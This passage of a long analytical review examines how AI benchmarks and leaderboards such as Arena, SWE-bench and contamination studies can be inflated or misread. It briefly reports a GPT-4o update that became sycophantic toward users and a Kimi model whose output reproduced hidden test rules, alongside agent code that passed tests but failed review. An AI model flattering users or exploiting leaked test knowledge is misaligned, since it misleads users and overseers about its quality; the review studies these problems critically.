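A researcher normally sees only the correlation between benchmark and votes. A fall from 0.90 to about 0.65 could mean that the benchmark has become worse, or that only the votes have. As in the earlier example, a habit that raises both scores hides the problem.

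Telling these cases apart requires a third measurement. For *VisionArena* (2024), a study of Arena's section for questions about images, experts rejudged a small sample of contests. Ratings computed from the experts' choices had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with ratings from visitors' votes. Excluding ties, on 100 contests that three experts judged, visitors agreed with experts 72% of the time and experts agreed with each other 77% of the time. If researchers repeated this check with new models every year, a fall in visitors' agreement with experts would suggest that developers had learned to win votes with tricks that don't work on experts. The check would miss any trick that works on both groups.

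### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and reported that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had a rating of 1417 on Arena. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, it ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Meta offered a different version of Maverick for download.

LMArena responded on 8 April that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the model's contests and promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard. By 12 April that version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

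Meta had labelled the entry experimental, and Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets and attributed complaints about uneven quality to early problems in the software other companies used to run the models. Those problems may have lost the downloadable version some votes, but LMArena's statement confirms that Meta had entered a different model.

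Visitors did prefer the experimental version's answers, which The Decoder describes as longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. The high rating misled people because they thought it applied to the model they could download. The drop of 30 places probably exaggerates how much less people liked that model, because many neighbouring models had nearly equal ratings. The two versions may also have differed in ways other than style, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of style.

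### Style control

Arena has a statistical correction for presentation, called style control. It adds terms to the Bradley-Terry model, much as length-controlled AlpacaEval does for an LLM judge:

P(A beats B) = logistic(ξ_A − ξ_B + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Each x is the difference between the two answers in one countable feature, such as length or the number of headings. Each β measures how much that feature sways voters and is the same for every model. A program estimates the strengths ξ and coefficients β together from all the votes. The site then ranks the models by ξ, which estimates how often each would win if both answers had the same style.

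Suppose A beats B in 60% of their contests, which is a lead of 70 points before any correction for length. If A's answers are always one standard deviation longer than B's and the coefficient for length is 0.3, length accounts for 52 of those points. The corrected lead is 18 points, so A would win about 53% of contests between answers of equal length.

The program can estimate the effect of length because the same model writes a longer answer than its opponent in some contests and a shorter one in others. If one model filled every answer with emoticons and no other model used any, nobody could tell from the votes whether people liked the emoticons or the model. Like AlpacaEval's length correction, style control may remove part of a model's real advantage.

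With style control, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth. The downloadable version ranked 32nd without style control, so length and formatting probably explain only a small part of the gap between the two versions. The experimental model's corrected rating still reflects other differences that voters noticed, such as its tone.

### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* claimed

At the end of the same month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* accused Arena of favouring a few large companies. Its lead researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. LMArena, which Contrary Research says grew from an academic side project into a company, had its own reputation to protect. It replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The table lists the main claims and LMArena's replies.

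| Claim | Evidence | LMArena's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4 | Contests collected from the site | Any developer may test as many variants as the site can handle |
| Publishing only the best of several variants raises the rating by 50 points or more | Simulation | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive |
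| The same model can receive different ratings if entered twice | Real votes on one pair of entries | The margins of error overlap |
| A few companies receive most of the data | Estimates from vote counts | The site shows the best models more often, for the users' benefit |
| Training on Arena data can raise a win rate by 112% | Real training, scored by an LLM judge | The test was Arena-Hard, without human votes |
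| Retiring models makes the rankings unreliable | Real counts of retired models; simulated effect on rankings | LMArena will mark retired models clearly |

### Counting the private variants

To find unreleased models, the researchers collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and prompted the unnamed models to identify themselves. They attributed 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They attributed another 16 to Meta from a smaller sample of the vision leaderboard.

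LMArena did not dispute the number 27 in its reply, but the number is approximate because some of the attributions rest on only one or two answers, and models can misidentify themselves. For example, several of LMArena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. The researchers recognised these systems by their names.

The two sides disagree more about whether private testing was fair than about how many models were tested. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes private testing as an unstated policy that only some developers knew about, and reports finding no private models from academic laboratories. LMArena points to a policy it published in March 2024 and says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Some of those models were part of Cohere's experiment for the paper, so they are weak evidence that Cohere had been using private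 testing all along.

### How much picking the best variant helps

The estimates of 11 and 50 points measure different things. According to the paper's appendix, the random error in an Arena rating has a standard deviation of about 347/√n points, where n is the number of votes on the model, or 6.3 points with 3,000 votes. If a developer enters 50 identical variants with that many votes each, the highest rating will be about 14 points too high on average. The paper's rougher formula gives 17.7 points and LMArena's simulation gives about 11, so the two sides nearly agree on how much luck alone raises the top rating.

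The larger figures depend on the assumption that the variants really differ. The main text of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, while a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points from 10. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the result depends entirely on how widely the researchers chose to spread the ratings. The two figures are also inconsistent, which is another reason not to rely on either.

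The appendix also covers a case where the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. The best-scoring of 50 variants would score about 47 points above the average variant. About 4 of those points would be luck, which new votes would gradually remove. The other 43 would remain, because visitors really do prefer that variant.

LMArena considers this a legitimate gain, since part of a benchmark's job is to help developers find their best model. That is a good argument if the variants differ in quality. If they differ mainly in charm, private testing lets a developer pick the one voters like most, and a gain like the 43 points weakens the link between votes and quality. In either case, a rival who enters only one variant doesn't get the gain.

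The researchers also tested this with real votes by entering Cohere's Aya Vision 8B model twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. With margins of error of about 20 points each, a difference that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so LMArena's reply is correct. The result still shows that a model can lose several places by chance.

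Two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. A gap this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, or more often if the researchers picked this pair from a larger set. This is the paper's best direct evidence that a choice between plausible final versions can matter on Arena. It is weak evidence of how much Meta gained, because nobody has published the ratings of Meta's private variants.

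### What Arena's data are worth

Developers also learn from the prompts that visitors send. A developer that runs its own model sees every prompt the model receives. If another company hosts the model, the developer may have to ask Arena for a 20% sample. By the paper's estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, based on how often their models took part.

LMArena objected that the paper put the share of open models at only 8.8%, when the true figure was 40.9%. Most of this difference comes from how "open" is defined. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models that people can download under more restrictive licences, for a total of 38.6%.

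The claim that some Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests needs more caution. The researchers took the highest rate for any model on any day, from samples of 100 to 200 contests a day. Picking the highest of many noisy figures inflates the rate, just as picking the best of many private variants inflates a model's score.

Access to past prompts helps developers because visitors submit some of them again. In about 197,000 single-turn conversations that Cohere received from Arena, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. A developer with enough data could train a model on some of the next month's prompts in advance.

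To measure the benefit, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times. Each run used about 166,000 examples, but a different share of them came from Arena. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers to the Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also ran MMLU.

| Share of Arena data in fine-tuning | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
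| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% with GPT-4o, rather than people, judging the answers. If Arena's voters had agreed with GPT-4o, that rise would have been worth about 200 rating points. The paper justifies using GPT-4o in place of voters by citing a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and Arena. As explained earlier, that figure holds only for difficult English prompts and after a correction for style. The later finding of 0.48 for LLM judges is another reason not to translate these win rates into votes.

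The experiment shows that Arena data can greatly improve a model's results on Arena-like prompts. The researchers interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, but training on ordinary requests could make a model more useful to the people who make them without teaching it any more law or biology. MMLU would not measure that improvement. A blind human comparison on prompts from outside Arena would better test whether the gain carries over.

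### Retired models

The researchers counted 205 of Arena's 243 public models as silently retired, meaning they took part in ten or fewer contests on average over seven weeks in early 2025. LMArena had officially listed only 47 as retired. Retirement can distort a ranking if visitors' requests change afterwards, and the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian but left the site early would have had little chance to benefit from this shift.

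The evidence that this changes rankings comes from a simulation with four invented models. One model beats another 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% of the time on a second kind, and retiring a model halfway through changes the order. The win rate between two real models rarely changes this much from one kind of task to another, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur but not that it is large.

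### When users' approval misled OpenAI

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, which, together with other changes, weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check.

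OpenAI's automatic tests had looked good, and the small group of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Its pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy.

The episode shows that people can approve of individual answers from a model they would be worse off using. It does not show how much user ratings alone can distort a model, because OpenAI changed several things at once. These were not Arena votes, but Arena has the same weakness because its voters also judge an answer as soon as they have read it, usually without finding out what would happen if they followed its advice.

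### Does one ranking suit everyone?

Even if every vote is honest, a leaderboard may combine the votes of people who want different things. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, used an early public collection of Arena votes on 20 models. They ranked the models separately for each of the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times, and compared each personal ranking with the overall one. With Bradley-Terry ratings, the average Spearman correlation was 0.04, and it was below 0.1 for 57% of users. They conclude that a single leaderboard is actively misleading for choosing a model. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, cites the result as evidence that human rankings depend on who votes.

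However, when Gârbacea and colleagues used Elo ratings on the same votes, the average correlation was 0.43 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.48). This figure should also have been close to zero if users' preferences were unrelated to the overall ranking. The researchers suggest that Elo smooths each user's ratings toward the aggregate. But they computed each user's ratings from that user's votes alone and started every model at the same value, which pulls the ratings toward equality rather than toward other users' rankings.

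The users sent an average of 59 different prompts each. At one vote per prompt, that gives only about six contests per model for each user. The error formula above gives a rough estimate of what would happen if every user had exactly the same preferences, assuming the models' true ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points. With that spread, the best of the 20 models would beat the worst nearly 90% of the time.

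| Votes by one user | Contests per model | Random error (SD) | Expected correlation with the overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 220 points | 0.41 |
| 59 | 5.9 | 143 points | 0.57 |
| 380 (the most active user) | 38 | 56 points | 0.87 |

Most users were nearer the top of this table than the bottom, so sparse votes could produce most of the gap between 0.43 and a perfect correlation, even if all users had the same taste. Their tastes may still differ, but the calculation gives no sign that the differences are as large as the headline figure suggests.

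But ordinary noise does not explain the 0.04. One possible cause is that the Bradley-Terry method does not work properly with so few votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* explains that the method has a unique, finite solution only if, however the models are divided into two groups, some model in each group has beaten one in the other. This condition fails if a model has won all its contests judged by a given user, or lost them all. If the models were equally good and there were no ties, about eight of the 20 would have such a record by chance after 25 votes, and about two after 59. The program's settings largely determine the ratings of models with such records.

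Even so, models that won everything should mostly end up near the top, so the correlation should still be clearly positive. Someone should check the calculation before treating 0.04 as a fact about users' tastes. The most direct check would be to simulate users who all share the overall preferences, give them the same numbers of votes as the real users, and run the same program. The researchers' significance tests only test whether the average correlation differs from zero, so they don't show whether 0.04 reflects taste.

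Gârbacea and colleagues also predicted users' ratings from the topics and style of their prompts. Their predictions had 35% less error for Elo and 12% less for Bradley-Terry than giving every user the average ratings. But they tested the predictions on only 18 users and chose the design of the prediction models based on results for those same users, so the improvement is probably overstated. The data are also old, covering 20 early models. Today's leading models are closer in quality, which could make personal taste matter more to their order.

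### What Arena has changed

After the Llama 4 episode, LMArena added the downloadable version of Maverick and tightened its rules. In its response to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, it promised to state openly that every developer may test several variants, and to mark retired models. It also promised to label a new model's rating provisional if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to keep the label until 2,000 new votes had arrived after the release. By April 2026, Arena's policy page included the rule on variants and the provisional label.

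If the site combines the new votes with the old ones, the winner's score will still be partly inflated by luck. In the example of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, another 2,000 votes would reduce the expected inflation from 14 points to about 9. Under the rule as first announced, a developer who tested exactly 10 identical variants would gain about 10 points by luck without receiving the label.

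LMArena has not adopted the paper's two strongest proposals, which were to publish the score of every variant tested and to limit each developer to a small fixed number of variants at a time, such as three. It replied that it publishes results only for models available to the public, and its 2026 policy sets no fixed limit. Readers of the leaderboard therefore still cannot tell how many unpublished variants a developer tried before the one they see.

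## Fresh test sets and statistical searches for inflated scores

Leaderboards don't show how hard developers worked to raise their scores, but researchers can write new questions and check whether the scores fall. They can also compare results on benchmarks that developers care about with results on others. These studies show whether competition inflates scores and whether it changes the order of systems, but they can't show how well a benchmark agrees with people because they involve no human judges. The order matters more here, because the correlation with human judgement stays the same if every system's score rises by the same amount.

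### New test sets for old benchmarks

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. For years, researchers compared image classifiers by their accuracy on the same ImageNet test photographs. Reusing a test this way can make its scores less reliable, even when everyone acts in good faith. *Measuring what Matters* explains that researchers keep the techniques that happen to suit a widely used benchmark, so a whole field can gradually overfit it.

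Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether this had happened. They built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, by closely following the original procedures, then ran a wide range of existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models stayed almost exactly the same.

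Each extra point on an old test set came with more than one extra point on the new one. If later models had improved by overfitting to the old photographs, their lead should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in scores to slightly harder images, not to overfitting. However, if overfitting had raised every model's old score equally, the result would be hard to distinguish from the effect of harder images.

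GSM1k (2024) applied the same idea to GSM8K, with newly written school mathematics problems. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) lists such replicas among the ways to detect contamination, since a model that has memorised the old problems should do worse on new ones. But a score can also be lower because the new problems are harder, so researchers need to know how an uncontaminated model would have done on them.

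### Paraphrased questions and deliberate leaks

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed existing answers from 47 public models to 3,691 questions from GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC (a set of science questions), and to paraphrases of those questions. A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording, while a model that has the skill but hasn't memorised the question should do about equally well on both.

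Even clean models did about 21 points worse on the HellaSwag paraphrases, because the rewording made the questions harder. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted the gap of a clean Llama 2 model from every other model's gap. They tested this method on Llama 2 models deliberately trained on the test questions. These models had an average advantage of 18.7 points on the original wording, whereas models trained only on the benchmarks' legitimate training questions had none.

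Among the public models, the ranking on original questions correlated at 0.997 with the ranking on paraphrases, and no model moved more than three places. With newly written questions instead of paraphrases, the correlation was 0.972. Most models had little or no extra advantage on the original wording. The largest extra advantage was 16.4 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K. In a simulation that inflated the scores of half the models on half the questions, the inflation had to reach about 16 points before the rank correlation fell below 0.97.

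A mostly accurate leaderboard can still rank a single model wrongly. Xiao and Cheng added the deliberately contaminated models to the GSM8K ranking, and two of them fell 10 and 17 places when paraphrases replaced the original questions.

The evidence for a stable order is stronger than the evidence for the other half of the paper's title. For the public models, the method measures only differences from Llama 2, so it cannot show whether all of them, including Llama 2, had inflated scores. The 47 models are also old and range from very small to 110 billion parameters. Models that differ this much are easier to rank consistently, so the order of a few similar models at the top could be much less stable.

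### Unequal contamination in 2026

The evidence from more recent models is more worrying. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* examined four public base models, which have not yet been fine-tuned into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if its full text, any options and the reference answer all matched.

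| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with no credit for leaked questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

This contamination affects some models more than others, so it can reorder a leaderboard. Baidu's ERNIE model falls from first place to last when leaked questions earn no credit. However, that rule is very harsh, because it assumes that the model could not have solved any leaked question without the leak.

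The published figures allow a fairer check using only the questions that did not leak. ERNIE solved about 86% of these on GSM8K, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. On OpenBookQA, where 85.4% of the questions leaked, it solved 97% of the rest and 99% of the leaked ones. Either ERNIE is good at such questions, or it had also memorised many that it did not reproduce word for word. These figures do not support ranking it last, and only new questions could show where it ranks.

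The researchers also reran MaxxBench, a 2026 benchmark that changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Kimi's lead shrank from 8 points to 5.5. The researchers take the drops as a sign of overfitting, but the changes may have made the tasks harder. The rerun did not include a model known to be unfamiliar with DeepSWE, which could have served the same purpose as the clean Llama 2 model.

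Terminal-Bench 4.0 provides more specific evidence. In this benchmark, an AI agent works in a real computing environment and hidden tests check the result. One task is to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for this task, its list included the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, which were not in the instructions. When the model solved tasks normally, its output contained apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. An automatic judge made these counts, and they do not show how many points the model gained.

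Continually replacing test questions reduces the risk of contamination, but *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) points out that a recent publication date does not by itself show that a test set is free of it.

### Training on the test task

A developer can also raise a score by training the model on questions that resemble the test's but don't appear in it. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt argue that such training distorts comparisons between models. If one developer trains a model on thousands of multiple-choice exam questions and a rival uses none, the first model may do better on MMLU even if the rival's would have done equally well after the same training. A fresh test set would not reveal this, because the training also helps with new questions of the same type.

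The remedy, called train-before-test, is to fine-tune every model on the same material for a task before the test, so that the test compares them after equal preparation.

Related benchmarks should agree more closely when developers prepare equally for them. The standard deviations used earlier were 1 for quality, 0.48 for random error and 1 for benchmark-specific gain. With these values, scores on two benchmarks that measure the same quality correlate at only 0.45 if developers' gains on one are unrelated to their gains on the other. Once preparation has made the gains equal across developers, the correlation rises to 0.81, with no change in the models' underlying quality.

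Tests on real models give similar results. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that, in the follow-up fine-tuning study, model rankings often differed substantially between related tasks but became more consistent after fine-tuning. The 2026 paper achieves a similar effect with a form of reinforcement learning that needs no separate training data. Afterwards, model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, were much more similar. The researchers also tried the method on held-out test sets to check whether it had merely fitted the models to the test.

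Some of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore comes from unequal practice rather than different abilities. The ranking after equal preparation is not necessarily closer to human judgement. Someone who will use a model as its developer supplies it may care about the practice it has already had. Outsiders also cannot fine-tune a model that its developer keeps private.

Agreement between benchmarks may have fallen recently. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. For MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and a harder mathematics test, this combination explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following months, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards.

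Krakauer attributes the decline to models that specialise in reasoning, but unequal practice or saturation could also cause it. He treats the results as provisional because there are so few models. With only four, even random scores would give a figure of at least 33%.

### The gaming check in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*

Instead of testing one benchmark at a time, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for inflation across many. They work at Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, and at Google DeepMind, which funded the study and whose own models are in the data. Their method puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale:

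score = logistic(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A program estimates all three quantities from 1,324 published scores. Because the units are arbitrary, the researchers anchor the scale by setting one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its α to 1. They usually use WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

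The gaming check asks whether models seem more capable on the benchmarks that developers care about:

1. Label a benchmark "optimised-for" if at least one of eight large developers has published a score on it.
2. Keep only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because those without the label tend to be newer and harder. Use nine with the label and ten without.
3. Estimate each model's capability from each group separately. Put one benchmark in both groups as the anchor, so that the two scales are comparable, and repeat with other anchors.
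4. Average the difference between the two estimates over models and anchors.
5. For each anchor, split the remaining benchmarks at random into two equal groups 100 times, to find out how large a difference chance alone produces.

On average, the models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the optimised-for benchmarks. Random splits often produced a difference that large. The p-values averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the anchor. Ho and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimised for benchmarks or reported scores selectively.

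The difference of 0.12 units is small compared with progress over time. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, so the difference is about 11% of the gap between them. It equals about two and a half months of progress at the paper's main estimate of 0.55 units a year. The paper's own figure is a sixth of a year, which fits its faster estimate of 0.69 units a year after April 2024. On WinoGrande, an extra 0.12 units would raise a model's score from 50% to 53%. But the ten best models are within about 0.2 units of each other, so a developer who alone gained 0.12 units could move up several places.

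The lack of significance is also weak evidence that there was no gaming. If chance differences are roughly normally distributed, p-values like these imply that the average difference would have been significant only if it reached about 0.2 to 0.25 units. That is roughly four to six months of progress, and at least as large as the gap between the best and tenth-best models.

The method would also miss several kinds of gaming. If every model gained equally on the optimised-for benchmarks, the program would rate those benchmarks as easy and leave the capability estimates almost unchanged. Unequal gains could change the models' ranking but can cancel out in an average over all models. A large gain on one benchmark would have little effect on an estimate based on nine or ten. Practice on a general type of task could raise scores in both groups.

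The check is even less sensitive because Ho and colleagues avoided models heavily optimised for a particular benchmark, such as systems built specifically for SWE-bench Verified. This makes sense for measuring general capability, but it leaves out the clearest cases of gaming. The label is also imprecise, because a developer can publish a score without having optimised for the benchmark.

Differences between individual models would reveal more than the average. Elsewhere in the paper, Ho and colleagues compare each model's scores with those predicted from its overall capability. Anthropic's Claude models tend to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. The researchers see this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. The pattern could reflect real differences in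 skill or gaming of the benchmarks, and testing the models on fresh coding and image tasks would help to tell which.

### How many benchmarks are saturated

A benchmark can also stop ranking the best models without any inflation, because they all score about the same. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this in 60 text benchmarks. They compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

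R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Saturation index = e^(−R²)

SE is the estimated standard error of the difference. An index close to 1 means the gap between the top five models is small compared with SE. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7), and 14 of these reached 0.9.

The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with private test sets were no less saturated than public ones. Only four of the 60 were private, though, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help.

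The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers estimate the error. They use the square root of the number of questions as the sample size so that very large benchmarks don't get extremely low index values. On a test with 10,000 questions, scores of 92% and 90% then give an index of 0.78, which counts as high saturation. If the sample size were the full 10,000, the same gap would be nearly five standard errors and the index would be almost zero.

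When Akhtar and colleagues used the real numbers, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, although the order of the benchmarks changed little (Spearman 0.92). The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated. Its finding that larger benchmarks are less saturated follows partly from the formula, because having more questions reduces the estimated error.

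Akhtar and colleagues note that saturation can be good news if it means that models have mastered the task. Either way, developers seem to move away from saturated benchmarks. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected results from the technical reports of 117 models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only 10 models had scores on GSM8K and 4 on HumanEval, while 56 had scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test. The reassuring studies of old public benchmarks are therefore partly about tests that most developers no longer report.

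### A difficulty level that lasted six weeks

A benchmark can still rank models usefully after its scores have lost their original meaning. For *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to draft 2,665 multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Taiwan from an existing collection of articles. They kept the 1,696 questions that at least one of seven openly available models got wrong. The seven models scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on these, which was the intended level of difficulty. They fixed the selection on 24 August 2026. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models they had tested scored above 74.6%, and the best reached 91.6%.

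The six-week figure reflects the choice of models as well as progress. The original seven models were all openly available, but Google's Gemini models, which took the top three places, are not. Some of the 22 models might have exceeded the range on the first day if the researchers had tested them then.

The ranking of models was more stable. To check that selecting hard questions had not distorted the ranking, Huang and colleagues chose questions using all but one of the models, then tested the one they had left out. They report that the resulting ranking always matched the ranking on the full set. But in their published results for six models, Gemma-3-27B and Nemotron-Super-120B, which are less than a point apart on the full set, change places. The other 14 pairs keep their order.

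For the larger group of models, the ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the ranking on the same team's benchmark of national examination questions. The correlation is still 0.89 among the 20 models that did best on the examinations. This supports the researchers' distinction between how long a benchmark can distinguish between models and how long its stated difficulty stays accurate, although both tests are multiple-choice and neither uses human ratings of the answers.

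The same project shows that the ranking of models can change for reasons unrelated to competition. The instructions to the models originally illustrated the answer format with a Chinese character instead of a letter from A to D. Mistral-Large-675B copied this style, so the scoring program could not recognise many of its answers. It scored 58.2% and came last. With corrected instructions, it scored 83.9% on the same benchmark and came first. Another model lost only 17 of 60,389 answers because of the faulty example. When a model's rank changes between two versions of a test, researchers therefore need to rule out such scoring faults before they blame contamination or gaming.

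## Expert review of work that passed an automatic test

Fresh questions can expose an inflated score, but a program still checks the answers. In professional work, a specialist who has to use or approve the result usually judges whether it is correct. Researchers have compared these two kinds of assessment most closely for computer code, using SWE-bench, a benchmark on which AI developers have widely reported scores for new models.

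### How SWE-bench scores a code change

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took its problems from 12 open-source projects written in the Python language. Each problem began as an issue, meaning a report of a bug or a missing feature, which a programmer later resolved with a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own change. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen:

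- tests that fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix
- tests that pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which catch damage to other features

The model earns credit only if every test passes. In 2024, OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500 that seemed clear and fair. These 500 make up SWE-bench Verified.

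Code that passes unit tests can still be hard to read, ignore the project's conventions, or lack documentation and new tests of its own. Maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, care about these problems because they will have to keep the code working.

### Changes that passed the tests but failed a review

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared automatic tests with human review in a small study, *Research Update* (2025). It gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent, a program that let Claude 3.7 Sonnet edit files and run code by itself. In 38% of runs (±19 percentage points), the agent's code passed the tests written by the projects' programmers. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the changes by hand and judged that none was ready to add to the projects without further work.

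Only four of those 15 changes had passed the tests. With none accepted out of four, the true acceptance rate for passing changes could still be as high as 60%. The reviewers also recorded what was wrong with each change:

| Problem | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
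| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other weaknesses in code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from failures in the core function, problems were about as common in changes that passed the test as in those that failed, so the test result did little to predict them. The passing changes were still useful. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one acceptable, while the original programmers had spent 1.3 hours on an average task. These are rough estimates by people who did not maintain the projects.

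METR (2026) then ran a larger study with four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's problems, without being told who or what had written each one. For comparison, METR mixed in 47 of the original human changes, which the projects had merged at the time.

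The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, all of which had been accepted once before, so a rejection is partly a matter of the reviewer's taste. METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%.

After the adjustment, the models' average acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their test score, compared with 35 points without it. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The maintainers accepted about 39% of the changes that had passed every test. This rate varied between models. LeadDev, a trade publication, puts the rejection rate for passing changes at between half and two-thirds.

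The adjustment is uncertain because the 68% is based on only 47 human changes. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 55% to 81%, so the difference could be anywhere from 16 to 30 points. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers ignored missing tests, which favoured the AI models, but the models could not revise a change after a first review, as a human programmer normally can. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

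Maintainers rejected some of the changes only for poor style. They found that others broke existing code or did not solve the issue, although these changes had passed every test. Those changes should have failed even by the benchmark's own standard.

### Whether the gap grew in newer models

If tests overstate every model's usefulness to the same degree, they have a constant flaw and have not decayed. Decay would mean that a passing change from a newer model is less likely to satisfy a maintainer than one from an older model. METR's five models came out between June 2024 and September 2025, and the gap between test scores and adjusted acceptance rates changed as follows:

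| Data included | Average gap (points) | Change per year (points) | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 | +9.6 | 5.5 |
| Without GPT-5 | 20.6 | +4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 | +21.4 | 7.6 |
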